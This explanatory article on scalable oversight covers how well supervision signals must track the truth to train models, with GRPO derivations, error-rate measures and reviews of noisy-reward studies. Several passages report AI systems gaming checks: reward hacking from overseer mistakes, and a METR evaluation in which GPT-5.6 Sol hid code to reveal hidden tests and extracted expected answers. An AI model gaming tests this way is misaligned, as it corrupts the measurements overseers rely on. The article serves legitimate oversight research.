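# Whether a supervision signal tracks the truth well enough to train an AI system, and how to measure it

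## Supervising a model whose work is hard to check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. For example, in May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner merged a change of just over a million lines into Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Up to about 64 instances of Claude, Anthropic's language model, had translated the whole project from one programming language (Zig) into another (Rust) in 11 days, which was too little time for anyone to read all the code carefully. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he checked it. He used a test suite that makes over a million assertions about how Bun should behave. At least two other instances reviewed the work of each instance that wrote code. The reviewers received only the changed lines and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner also read much of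 the code himself, comparing the old version with the new.

The new version passed every test on all six platforms but still had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. One came from a line of code inside a debugging check. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust drops it from the build that users receive, so live reloading broke for some projects even though it worked in the developers' debug builds. Nineteen is a small number for a million lines, the team has fixed them all, and Sumner lists 128 old bugs that the new version removes. But the 19 are only the regressions people have found so far, and the count comes from an employee of the company that makes the model. The tests missed all of them, so passing those tests doesn't indicate how many regressions remain.

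*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a future model writes a million lines of complicated code and people cannot reliably judge whether it does what the user intended or is safe to run. Two definitions of the problem are in use. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, which treats people's attention as the scarce resource. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, so the shortage is of human ability.

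The first limit on human review seems to be attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for an expert to understand. Two studies of code review offer some support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without writing a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its dataset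 from the code-hosting site GitHub got no review. These findings don't establish that quality fell. The study of 802 developers found no rise in reverted changes or later fixes, and it covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

The target is the property that the output should have, which in Sumner's case is that the new Bun behaves like the old one. The overseer is the person, model or test suite that judges the output, or a combination of these, as with Bun. The supervision signal is the overseer's score, label or verdict when someone uses it to train a model. The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning and means only a mapping from each prompt to a probability for every possible output. A reference label is the best obtainable verdict on the target. The tester uses it only to find the overseer's mistakes, and so keeps it from the overseer.

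### How a signal changes a model

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on a signal. One algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is simple enough to follow by hand, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of GRPO into four steps.

1. Take one prompt and sample several outputs from the policy, say eight attempts at a programming problem.
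2. Have the overseer score each attempt. With a pass-or-fail overseer the reward $r_i$ is 1 or 0.
3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group. This gives the attempt's advantage, $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8) + \epsilon}$$

4. Adjust the model's weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, each in proportion to its advantage.

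The $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. One such update changes the model only slightly, and training repeats it over many prompts.

This calculation depends only on which programs pass the tests, not on which are correct. If one of the two passing programs is broken in a way the tests miss, it gets the same +1.73 as the sound one. If a faulty test fails a correct program, the update makes that program less likely, along with the bad ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the overseer accepts, including mistakes.

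Because the third step uses only differences within the group, every advantage is zero when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a policy never produces a good answer to a prompt, even a perfect overseer can't help it there, because the signal can only reinforce outputs that the policy already sometimes produces.

The same signal can also be used without changing the policy's weights, which takes less compute than training. In best-of-N selection, one samples N outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This is safer than training in one way, since the policy can't adapt to the overseer, but selection also favors outputs that the overseer overrates. Suppose the policy always gets a problem wrong and the overseer approves 5% of wrong answers at random. Among 64 samples, the chance that the overseer approves at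 least one wrong answer is about 96%.

### Where signals come from

The oldest common form of supervision uses human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model scores outputs during training because people can't rate them as fast as the first model generates them. Its scores therefore approximate what the raters would prefer, which in turn approximates what is actually good.

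A language model can also judge the output directly. Developers give it the output, often with a correct answer or a list of criteria (a rubric), and ask for a verdict. This is the natural choice where no mechanical check exists, as in open-ended writing or parts of medicine.

Automatic tests are the third form. A program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with an answer key, or it runs generated code against unit tests, which check that a given input yields the expected result. These tests take little effort to run. Checkers have faults of their own, though developers long assumed that such signals were hard to game. For example, a checker that compares strings of text may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2".

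### Two kinds of mistake

A pass-or-fail overseer can make a mistake by approving a bad output or by rejecting a good one. A table of counts records these two errors separately. This example uses invented figures for 1,000 outputs, and the tester also has a reference label for each output.

| Reference label | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good output | 340 | 60 | 400 |
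| Bad output | 120 | 480 | 600 |

The true positive rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer approves, here 340 out of 400, or 0.85. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it approves, here 120 out of 600, or 0.20. The 60 rejected good outputs are false negatives, and the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

Each rate is calculated within its own row, so neither depends on how many outputs are good. The share of approved outputs that are bad does depend on it. Here 120 of the 460 approved outputs are bad, about a quarter. If the same overseer judges harder problems, on which only 100 of 1,000 outputs are good, it approves 85 good outputs and 180 bad ones, so more than two thirds of its approvals are wrong. Those approvals would be useless to someone who needed to rely on each one, but training can still benefit from them, because to a first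 approximation it needs only that good outputs pass more often than bad ones. The difference between the two rates is called Youden's index, and its sign matters most for training.

Real overseers differ in the kinds of errors they make. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones. Both did much better than chance, but a policy could learn wrong answers only from the language model.

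### Helping an overseer that falls short

Much of the research on scalable oversight aims to help a weak overseer judge better than it could alone by giving it help from other models. Three methods are common.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The method is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, on the assumption that exposing a lie is easier than defending it.

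In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before ruling. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. This imitates a bad case of RLHF and makes consultancy mostly a baseline that debate should outperform.

In critique, a model lists the faults in an output, and the overseer uses the list to grade the output. The method depends on faults being easier to find than to avoid. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated code reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code.

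Whether scalable oversight is used outside research depends on how the term is defined. Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. But OpenAI's reviewer checks every proposed code change inside the company, so their claim seems to hold only if the term is reserved for structured schemes such as debate. For debate, the claim looks right based on published work. Kenton and colleagues measured how often their judges were correct, as a proxy for how good a training signal the verdicts would be, but they didn't train any models on those verdicts.

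When somebody does train on a weak signal, the result needs a scale. Burns and colleagues supplied one, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) describes experiments in which a small model plays the overseer and labels examples to train a much larger one. The experiments compare the large model's accuracy after this training with a floor, the small model's own accuracy, and a ceiling, the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the floor is 60%, the ceiling 90% and the result 75%, training has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly half of the gap across a range of language tasks when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training objective that favoured confident predictions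 raised the figure to nearly 80%.

The ratio is convenient but easy to misread. It is 1 when the weak signal works as well as correct labels, 0 when the large model performs only as well as its overseer, and negative when the model performs worse. When the floor and ceiling are close together, a point or two of noise can change the ratio substantially. Computing the ceiling also requires correct labels, which an overseer of really hard work doesn't have, so the ratio is suited to trial runs on tasks with known answers.

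### Training a model and catching a bad output

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that people use "scalable oversight" to mean two things. One is a training method that makes honest or otherwise good behaviour the best policy for the model. The other is a run-time check that catches a model when it says something false or does something bad. Sumner's tests and reviewers were a run-time check, because they determined what went into Bun without changing any model's weights.

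Reviewing code for human engineers and training a model call for different checkers. Trębacz and colleagues found that people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time with false alarms, so they accepted that theirs would miss some real bugs. For the checks used in training, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Those checks can also use extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer would have to guess. They warn that using a single checker for both purposes risks failing at both.

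A mistake also has different consequences in each use. At run time, a false approval lets through one bad output, which somebody may later find and fix, as happened 19 times with Bun. In training, a false approval makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs, which the overseer then approves too. This is how reward hacking starts: the training signal rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same or gets worse. An overseer that is good enough to screen finished work may therefore be unfit to train on. From here on, the main subject is training.

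The steps in testing a training signal have a natural order, since most need the result of an earlier one. The tester first decides how closely the signal has to follow the truth, because without a threshold no measurement can pass or fail. The tester then defines the target, collects reference labels for it and scores the overseer against them. An overseer can score well overall and still make the mistakes that do most damage in training, which are those tied to a feature that a policy can learn to produce, so the tester looks for these next. If several oversight methods are available, it makes sense to compare how much more each one rewards a model for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. All of this can happen before training. Once training begins, the policy's outputs change and the earlier measurements no longer describe them, so the tester repeats the measurements on fresh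 outputs. After training, the tester works out how much of any improvement the signal caused. For tasks without reference labels, the tester has to look for indirect evidence.

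## How closely a signal must follow the truth before training on it helps

Training on a signal can help as long as, among the outputs the policy produces, better ones tend to score higher. The strength of that tendency determines how fast the policy improves, and a short derivation expresses it as a measurable quantity.

### The general condition

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives output $y$, $S(y)$ the score that the overseer gives it, and $T(y)$ its true value on the target. Suppose that training makes each output's probability grow in proportion to its advantage, which here is simply the distance between its score and the policy's average score $\bar S$. With $t$ for training time and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the average true value then changes like this:

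$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \eta\,\pi(y)\,[S(y)-\bar S]$$

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[T]}{dt} = \sum_y T(y)\,\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt} = \eta\sum_y \pi(y)\,T(y)\,[S(y)-\bar S]$$

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[T]}{dt} = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[ST]-\mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[T]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(S,T)$$

Training on the signal improves the policy when the covariance between outputs' scores and their true value is positive, meaning that outputs with above-average scores tend to have above-average true value. If the covariance is zero, the average true value doesn't change, and if it is negative, training makes the policy worse. This relation is the selection part of the Price equation from biology, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives in full. In that equation, a trait spreads at a rate set by its covariance with fitness, plus a term for changes between parent and offspring. The second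 term is zero here because an output's true value doesn't change when the policy repeats it.

A rising reward curve is poor evidence of progress. If we replace $T$ with $S$ in the derivation, the covariance becomes the variance of $S$, which is positive unless every output scores the same. The average score therefore rises whether or not the signal tracks the truth. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a closely related identity to draw the same conclusion, that the score rises while the true value stalls or falls whenever the score varies but doesn't covary positively with the truth.

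The derivation leaves out some features of real training. It assumes tiny steps and an average over every possible output, while GRPO samples perhaps eight or sixteen outputs per prompt, which adds random drift. It also assumes that each output's probability can move independently, but a neural network's outputs all share the same weights, so changing one output's probability affects others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives the extra terms that result from this sharing for a simple class of policies. When training raises one output's probability, it also raises the probability of outputs with similar internal features, so a bad output can gain probability because it resembles good ones that the overseer approved.

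The growth law in the first line is also an idealisation. Rad and colleagues show that it holds for small steps when a penalty keeps each update close to the current policy. A plain gradient step gives extra weight to outputs that are already common, so a wrong score on one very common output can outweigh correct scores on many rare ones.

The condition applies without any small-step approximation when a developer samples many outputs, keeps those the overseer approves and trains the policy to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this method. If the policy imitates the approved outputs perfectly, the average true value rises by exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)/\bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the share of outputs the overseer approves. For the overseer in the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, imitation raises the share of good outputs from 40% to 74%, because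 340 of the 460 approved outputs are good. On the harder problems, where most of its approvals are wrong, the share still rises from 10% to 32%. Russo's result does not account for finite data or the limits of what a network can learn, so real gains would be smaller.

### A pass-or-fail overseer

Suppose now that outputs are simply good or bad, that the overseer passes or fails them, and that a share $p$ of the policy's outputs is bad. The covariance then becomes

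$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,T) = J\,p(1-p), \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is never negative, the sign of Youden's index $J$ decides whether training helps or harms.

GRPO adds a complication, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rad and colleagues worked out what this does to the share of bad outputs:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

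Here $s(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $q=(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}+p\,\mathrm{FPR}$ is the overall approval rate. $J/s(p)$ is the average advantage of a good output minus that of a bad one. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because the policy must sample both kinds of output to learn from the contrast. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's internal scores change.

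The fraction is easier to interpret after one more step. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the verdict and the reference label, so it equals their covariance divided by both standard deviations. The label's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{J\,p(1-p)}{s(p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{J}{s(p)} = \frac{\mathrm{MCC}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\;\mathrm{MCC}\;[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

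A perfect overseer has an MCC of 1, so at any given $p$, an imperfect overseer's MCC is its speed as a fraction of a perfect overseer's.

Suppose half of the outputs are bad, and the overseer passes 70% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. Then $J$ is 0.2, the approval rate is 0.6 and $s(p)$ is about 0.49. The MCC is about 0.20, so the policy learns about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect overseer. If the overseer instead passes 50% of the good outputs and 60% of the bad ones, the MCC is about −0.10, so the policy gets worse, about a tenth as fast as it would improve with a perfect overseer.

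The MCC depends on what share of outputs are good, while $J$ doesn't, and this affects how many steps training takes. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect signal. Their equation gives that figure when half the outputs are good and the overseer approves half of all outputs. On a prompt where only 10% of outputs are good, an overseer with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25 still has a $J$ of 0.5, but its MCC is 0.33, so learning at that point takes about three times as many steps.

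### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its unit tests to check whether it was correct, then altered the verdict at random to produce chosen error rates. Each training run used groups of eight programs and 1,410 updates, about two passes through the problems, and they repeated each setting five times. The accuracy figures below are the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt. The model started at 12.8%. The MCC column applies the formula above and isn't from the paper. It relies on the rough assumption that 12.8% of the outputs for every prompt were good at the start.

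| TPR | FPR | J | MCC at the start | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.52 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.07 | 0.2% |

As the equation predicts, training improved the model at every positive $J$, changed it little when $J$ was zero, and ruined it when $J$ was negative.

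The two settings with a $J$ of 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. Training on the overseer that rejected 70% of good programs but never passed a bad one helped more than training on the one that passed every good program and 70% of the bad ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear late in training, but that part of their theory favours an overseer with no false negatives, which did worse here. The MCC at the start of training explains the result better. When good outputs are rare, false positives far outnumber the correct approvals and lower the MCC more than false negatives do. The reverse is true when most outputs are good.

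The second and third overseers start with the same MCC, yet one added 5.8 points and the other 3.2, so the MCC doesn't explain everything in the table. The small group size is a likely reason for the difference. When few programs are good, an overseer that passes only 30% of the good ones approves nothing in nearly three quarters of groups of eight, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The overseer with a $J$ of 0.7 approves nothing in about 6% of groups. The equation doesn't capture this effect because it averages over all possible outputs.

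The inverted signal also did far more damage than an MCC of −0.07 would suggest, so a $J$ slightly below zero can be disastrous for training. Rad and colleagues suspect that their training software contributed, because it gives zero reward to answers that exceed the length limit, and a deteriorating model may produce more of them. It also seems plausible that one bad habit, such as writing code that never runs, can make a model fail every problem, while solving them takes many separate skills.

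The title *Rate or Fate?* refers to a stronger claim, that in theory any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same perfect accuracy and noise only delays it. The experiments make only two passes through the data, too few to test this, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open. Developers also often penalise a policy for moving away from the model it started as. In the paper's theory, training with this penalty settles where the signal and the penalty balance. A weaker signal settles closer to the starting point, so noise affects where training ends as well as how long it takes. The experiments set this penalty to zero.

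### What a measurement has to cover

GRPO compares an output only with other outputs for the same prompt, so the condition has to hold within each prompt. If prompts are pooled, $J$ can be high even when the signal is useless within every prompt. For example, an overseer might be able to tell easy problems from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of the problems are easy, 90% of the answers to them are right, and the overseer approves a random 90% of all answers to them. On the hard half, 10% of the answers are right, and it approves a random 10%. Over all the answers, the true positive rate is 0.82 and the false positive rate is 0.18, so $J$ is 0.64. Within every prompt $J$ is zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Even when the average $J$ is positive, $J$ can be negative on a minority of prompts, where the policy gets worse. A tester therefore needs several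 outputs for each prompt and has to calculate $J$ within prompts before averaging.

The condition also depends on the current policy, because the covariance weights each output by the probability that the policy produces it. A test on another model's outputs may therefore give the wrong answer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models on different mixtures of public comparisons of other models' answers and comparisons of answers from the policy they were about to train. A reward model trained only on the public comparisons ranked 76% of public pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% of public pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly, and it was better for training the policy. Reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers and low accuracy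 on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking.

The overseer's mistakes on outputs that the policy almost never produces do little harm at first. Shang and colleagues prove this even for an idealised update that accounts for every possible output, but their guarantee weakens exponentially as training gets longer. Training can make a rare output common, and the overseer's mistakes about it then do more harm, so a single measurement of $J$ goes out of date.

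Good outputs also have to occur often enough for training to help. The factor $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$ is zero when no outputs are good and tiny when few are. Learning is fastest when half of the outputs are good. When only 1% are good, it is less than a hundredth as fast, even with a perfect overseer. A tester who finds a high $J$ on very hard prompts should therefore check how often the policy succeeds on them before expecting improvement.

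Mutual information, the amount by which knowing the verdict reduces uncertainty about the label, is the usual measure of how much information a signal carries about the truth. It can't show whether training on the signal will help, because it ignores direction. An overseer that rejects every good output and approves every bad one carries as much information as a perfect overseer, but training on its verdicts would be as harmful as possible. Direction matters for weak signals too. When half of the outputs are good, an overseer with a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.6 carries 0.007 bits per verdict, and so does one with the two rates swapped. Training on the first overseer's verdicts reverses learning, while training on the second's produces slow learning. Somebody who knew that a signal was inverted could flip it and use it, but finding that out requires reference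 labels.

### Random errors over a longer run

A second group of experiments found much more tolerance for noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. With a chosen probability, they swapped passes and fails in all the test results for a group of 16 programs. They redrew this noise each time a problem came up, and ran each noise level three to six times with different random seeds. They scored the model on 90 other problems, using correct test results.

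When noise inverts a share $n$ of the groups, both error rates equal $n$ and $J$ is $1-2n$, so $J$ is 0.6 at 20% noise and 0.4 at 30%. The model started with a mean score of 0.487. With clean rewards, it reached an average of 0.890 over two fixed evaluations late in training. With up to 20% noise, the average stayed within one percentage point of the clean-reward result, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. The best score from each run was 8.3 points lower with 40% noise than with clean rewards, and 30.1 points lower with 50% noise.

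At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and at 50% noise it runs from a loss of 12 points to a loss of 48. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold, and the title of their paper is stronger than its conclusions.

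Even at 50% noise, where $J$ for the test results is zero, the model finished above its starting score. Plesner and colleagues didn't add noise to the fixed penalty for programs outside a proper code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. A zero-information setting has to remove the information from every part of the reward, which is easy to miss when running such a test.

A $J$ of 0.4 did little harm here, while 0.3 removed more than half of the improvement in the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B. Two differences may explain this: how often the model saw each problem and what form the noise took. With 48 prompts in each of about 260 rounds, the model saw each problem around 33 times instead of twice, with new noise each time. Errors of this kind average out, and a slower learner has time to catch up. Inverting the results for a whole group either keeps the ranking of the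 programs intact or reverses it exactly, so the average update over many rounds is the correct one at $1-2n$ times its strength. Noise that affects programs separately scrambles the ranking inside a group. At 10% noise, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, inverting results for individual programs gave 0.864, and inverting individual test results gave 0.854, compared with 0.900 without noise. The figures for individual programs and individual tests rest on only two runs each, but they suggest that equal error rates can produce different amounts of learning.

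Real overseers also repeat their mistakes. A test suite that misses a bug misses it on every pass through the data, and random noise that is redrawn on each pass doesn't reproduce that. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the results they should have accepted, so a high true positive rate didn't prevent the decline. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates, but the decline seems to come from systematic errors, which random noise excludes by design.

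Studies of mathematics have reached conflicting results on whether noisy rewards hurt performance. Plesner and colleagues cite one study in which Qwen models learned even from incorrect rewards, and a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang (2026), who found that noise does hurt.

### Accurate scores with too little spread

Many signals are graded scores instead of passes and fails, and for these the size of the differences matters as well as their direction. The covariance can be split into three factors:

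$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,T) = \mathrm{Corr}(S,T)\times \mathrm{sd}(S)\times \mathrm{sd}(T)$$

If the training algorithm doesn't rescale scores within each prompt, a model learns very slowly from a signal that gives every output nearly the same score, even if the signal agrees perfectly with the truth.

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50 counts as much as a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks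 almost every pair wrongly. Their proof uses a specially constructed inaccurate model, which gives one very good output a much higher score than everything else.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong public reward model as the truth. They built a perfectly accurate signal with little spread by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. After all the reward models were rescaled to a common range, this signal had a variance of 0.111 over the policy's outputs. The policy improved considerably faster with a reward model that ranked only 66% of its pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training this advantage faded, and the true reward levelled off or began to fall as the policy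 exploited the reward model's mistakes.

Across the signals Razin and colleagues tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass, accuracy on the policy's outputs at −0.28, and the average of accuracy and variance at 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general result, because there were only a few signals and one had been built to be accurate but slow to train with. Variance is also no use without accuracy. Among four public reward models they compared, the one with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true value didn't rise to match.

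This problem should be smaller in GRPO, which divides by the spread of scores within each group and so largely cancels a uniform shrinking of the scores. The main experiments used another algorithm, RLOO, which subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the spread. A tester therefore has to know which algorithm will use the signal. The policy also matters, because a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and give almost equal scores to another's. As a result, no single reward model is best for all policies.

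Developers can increase the spread by turning a graded score into a pass mark, though this may weaken the correlation. Russo illustrates the trade-off with 100 options. One has an average payoff of 0.9, and its payoffs are nearly always close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 but vary widely, with many payoffs near 0 or 1. A fairly high pass mark separates the good option from the rest more sharply than the raw payoff does, and training improves faster. If the mark is set higher still, the good option rarely reaches it and the volatile ones often do by luck, so training on the passes lowers the average payoff.

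The covariance gives only the current rate of improvement, and the signal that is best now may not be best over a whole run. Shang and colleagues show how even the true reward can slow a policy's improvement. Suppose a mediocre output is much more common at the start than the best one. Both score above average, but the mediocre output's probability grows faster because the policy produces it more often, and training can then stall around it for an arbitrarily long time. An overseer that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low score prevents this stall. This matters when designing rewards for code and mathematics, where developers may give partial credit for partly correct answers. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, partial credit could hinder training when the model was noticeably more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

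## Deciding what counts as true and obtaining reference labels

The calculations so far relied on knowing which outputs were good. In a real test, the tester has to define "good" and then find out which outputs meet that definition, even though the overseer can't reliably tell.

### Choosing the target

A tester can ask whether an output's final answer is correct, whether the reasoning behind it is sound, or whether the model behaved acceptably while producing it. These usually go together, but a model can reach a correct answer through a bad argument or by breaking the rules.

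An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, shows how much can depend on this choice. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

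METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026) puts the lower figure roughly level with the time horizon of the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the higher one is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. This wasn't a neutral compromise, because it removed all the data for several long tasks that strongly affect the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

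The choice of target can reverse the ranking of two overseers. Suppose that, of 1,000 outputs, 300 solve the task within the rules, 200 pass the tests by cheating and 500 fail. One overseer is the test suite, and the other is a reviewer who also reads the log of the model's actions and rejects every cheat. If the target is passing the tests, the test suite has a $J$ of 1 and the reviewer 0.6, because the reviewer rejects 200 of the 500 outputs that pass. If the target is solving the task within the rules, the reviewer has a $J$ of 1 and the test suite 0.71.

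If the target includes how a model behaves, it needs written rules, because people disagree about what counts as cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped a coding benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' change histories. But a developer on a real project would be right to look there. METR believes that the exact wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a tester should settle the rules before collecting any outputs.

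Sound reasoning is harder to label than either a final answer or conduct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected arguments about whether short programs were correct, and picked out about 300 that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model they tested could say what was wrong with the argument in 40% of them. Human programmers matched the reference explanation in only 26%, which suggests that some of the arguments have no single fault that experts would agree on. When models only had to judge whether an argument reached the right verdict, the best one scored 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Labels for reasoning will therefore be noisier, so it makes sense to label answers, reasoning and conduct separately and calculate $J$ for each.

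### Tasks with known answers

The easiest labels to obtain come from problems that already have an answer key or a test suite, which the tester withholds from the overseer. This simulates a gap in tools, because the overseer lacks only a mechanical way to check the answer. The tester can collect thousands of these labels with almost no work, but they cover only the final answer.

Published tasks also end up in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. If the overseer is a language model that has seen the answers, its $J$ on such problems will be higher than on new ones.

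Testers can also create a gap by hiding evidence from the judge. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In one use, two debaters read the whole story and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Anyone who reads the story can answer the questions, so the labels are easy to obtain and fairly reliable. The judge has normal ability and lacks only knowledge of the story. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman reports that human judges reached about 84% accuracy after months of practice and confidently chose the wrong answer in 6% or 7% of cases.

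This kind of gap is easy to close by accident. In a long enough debate, the debaters end up quoting the entire story, so the judge can read it and ignore the arguments. The stories are also on the web, so Bowman's group had to keep the judges offline.

### Experts above a non-expert overseer

A more realistic gap is the one between people who know a subject and people who don't. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to supervise the model, and the experts then judge how well it did. Cotra called this "sandwiching" and gave three examples: people who can't code supervising a programming model, people who know little economics or physics supervising a model that answers questions about them, and people who speak only one of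 two languages supervising a translation model. The test works only if no expert knowledge reaches the non-experts, and Cotra agreed with a commenter who wanted the experts kept out of training entirely.

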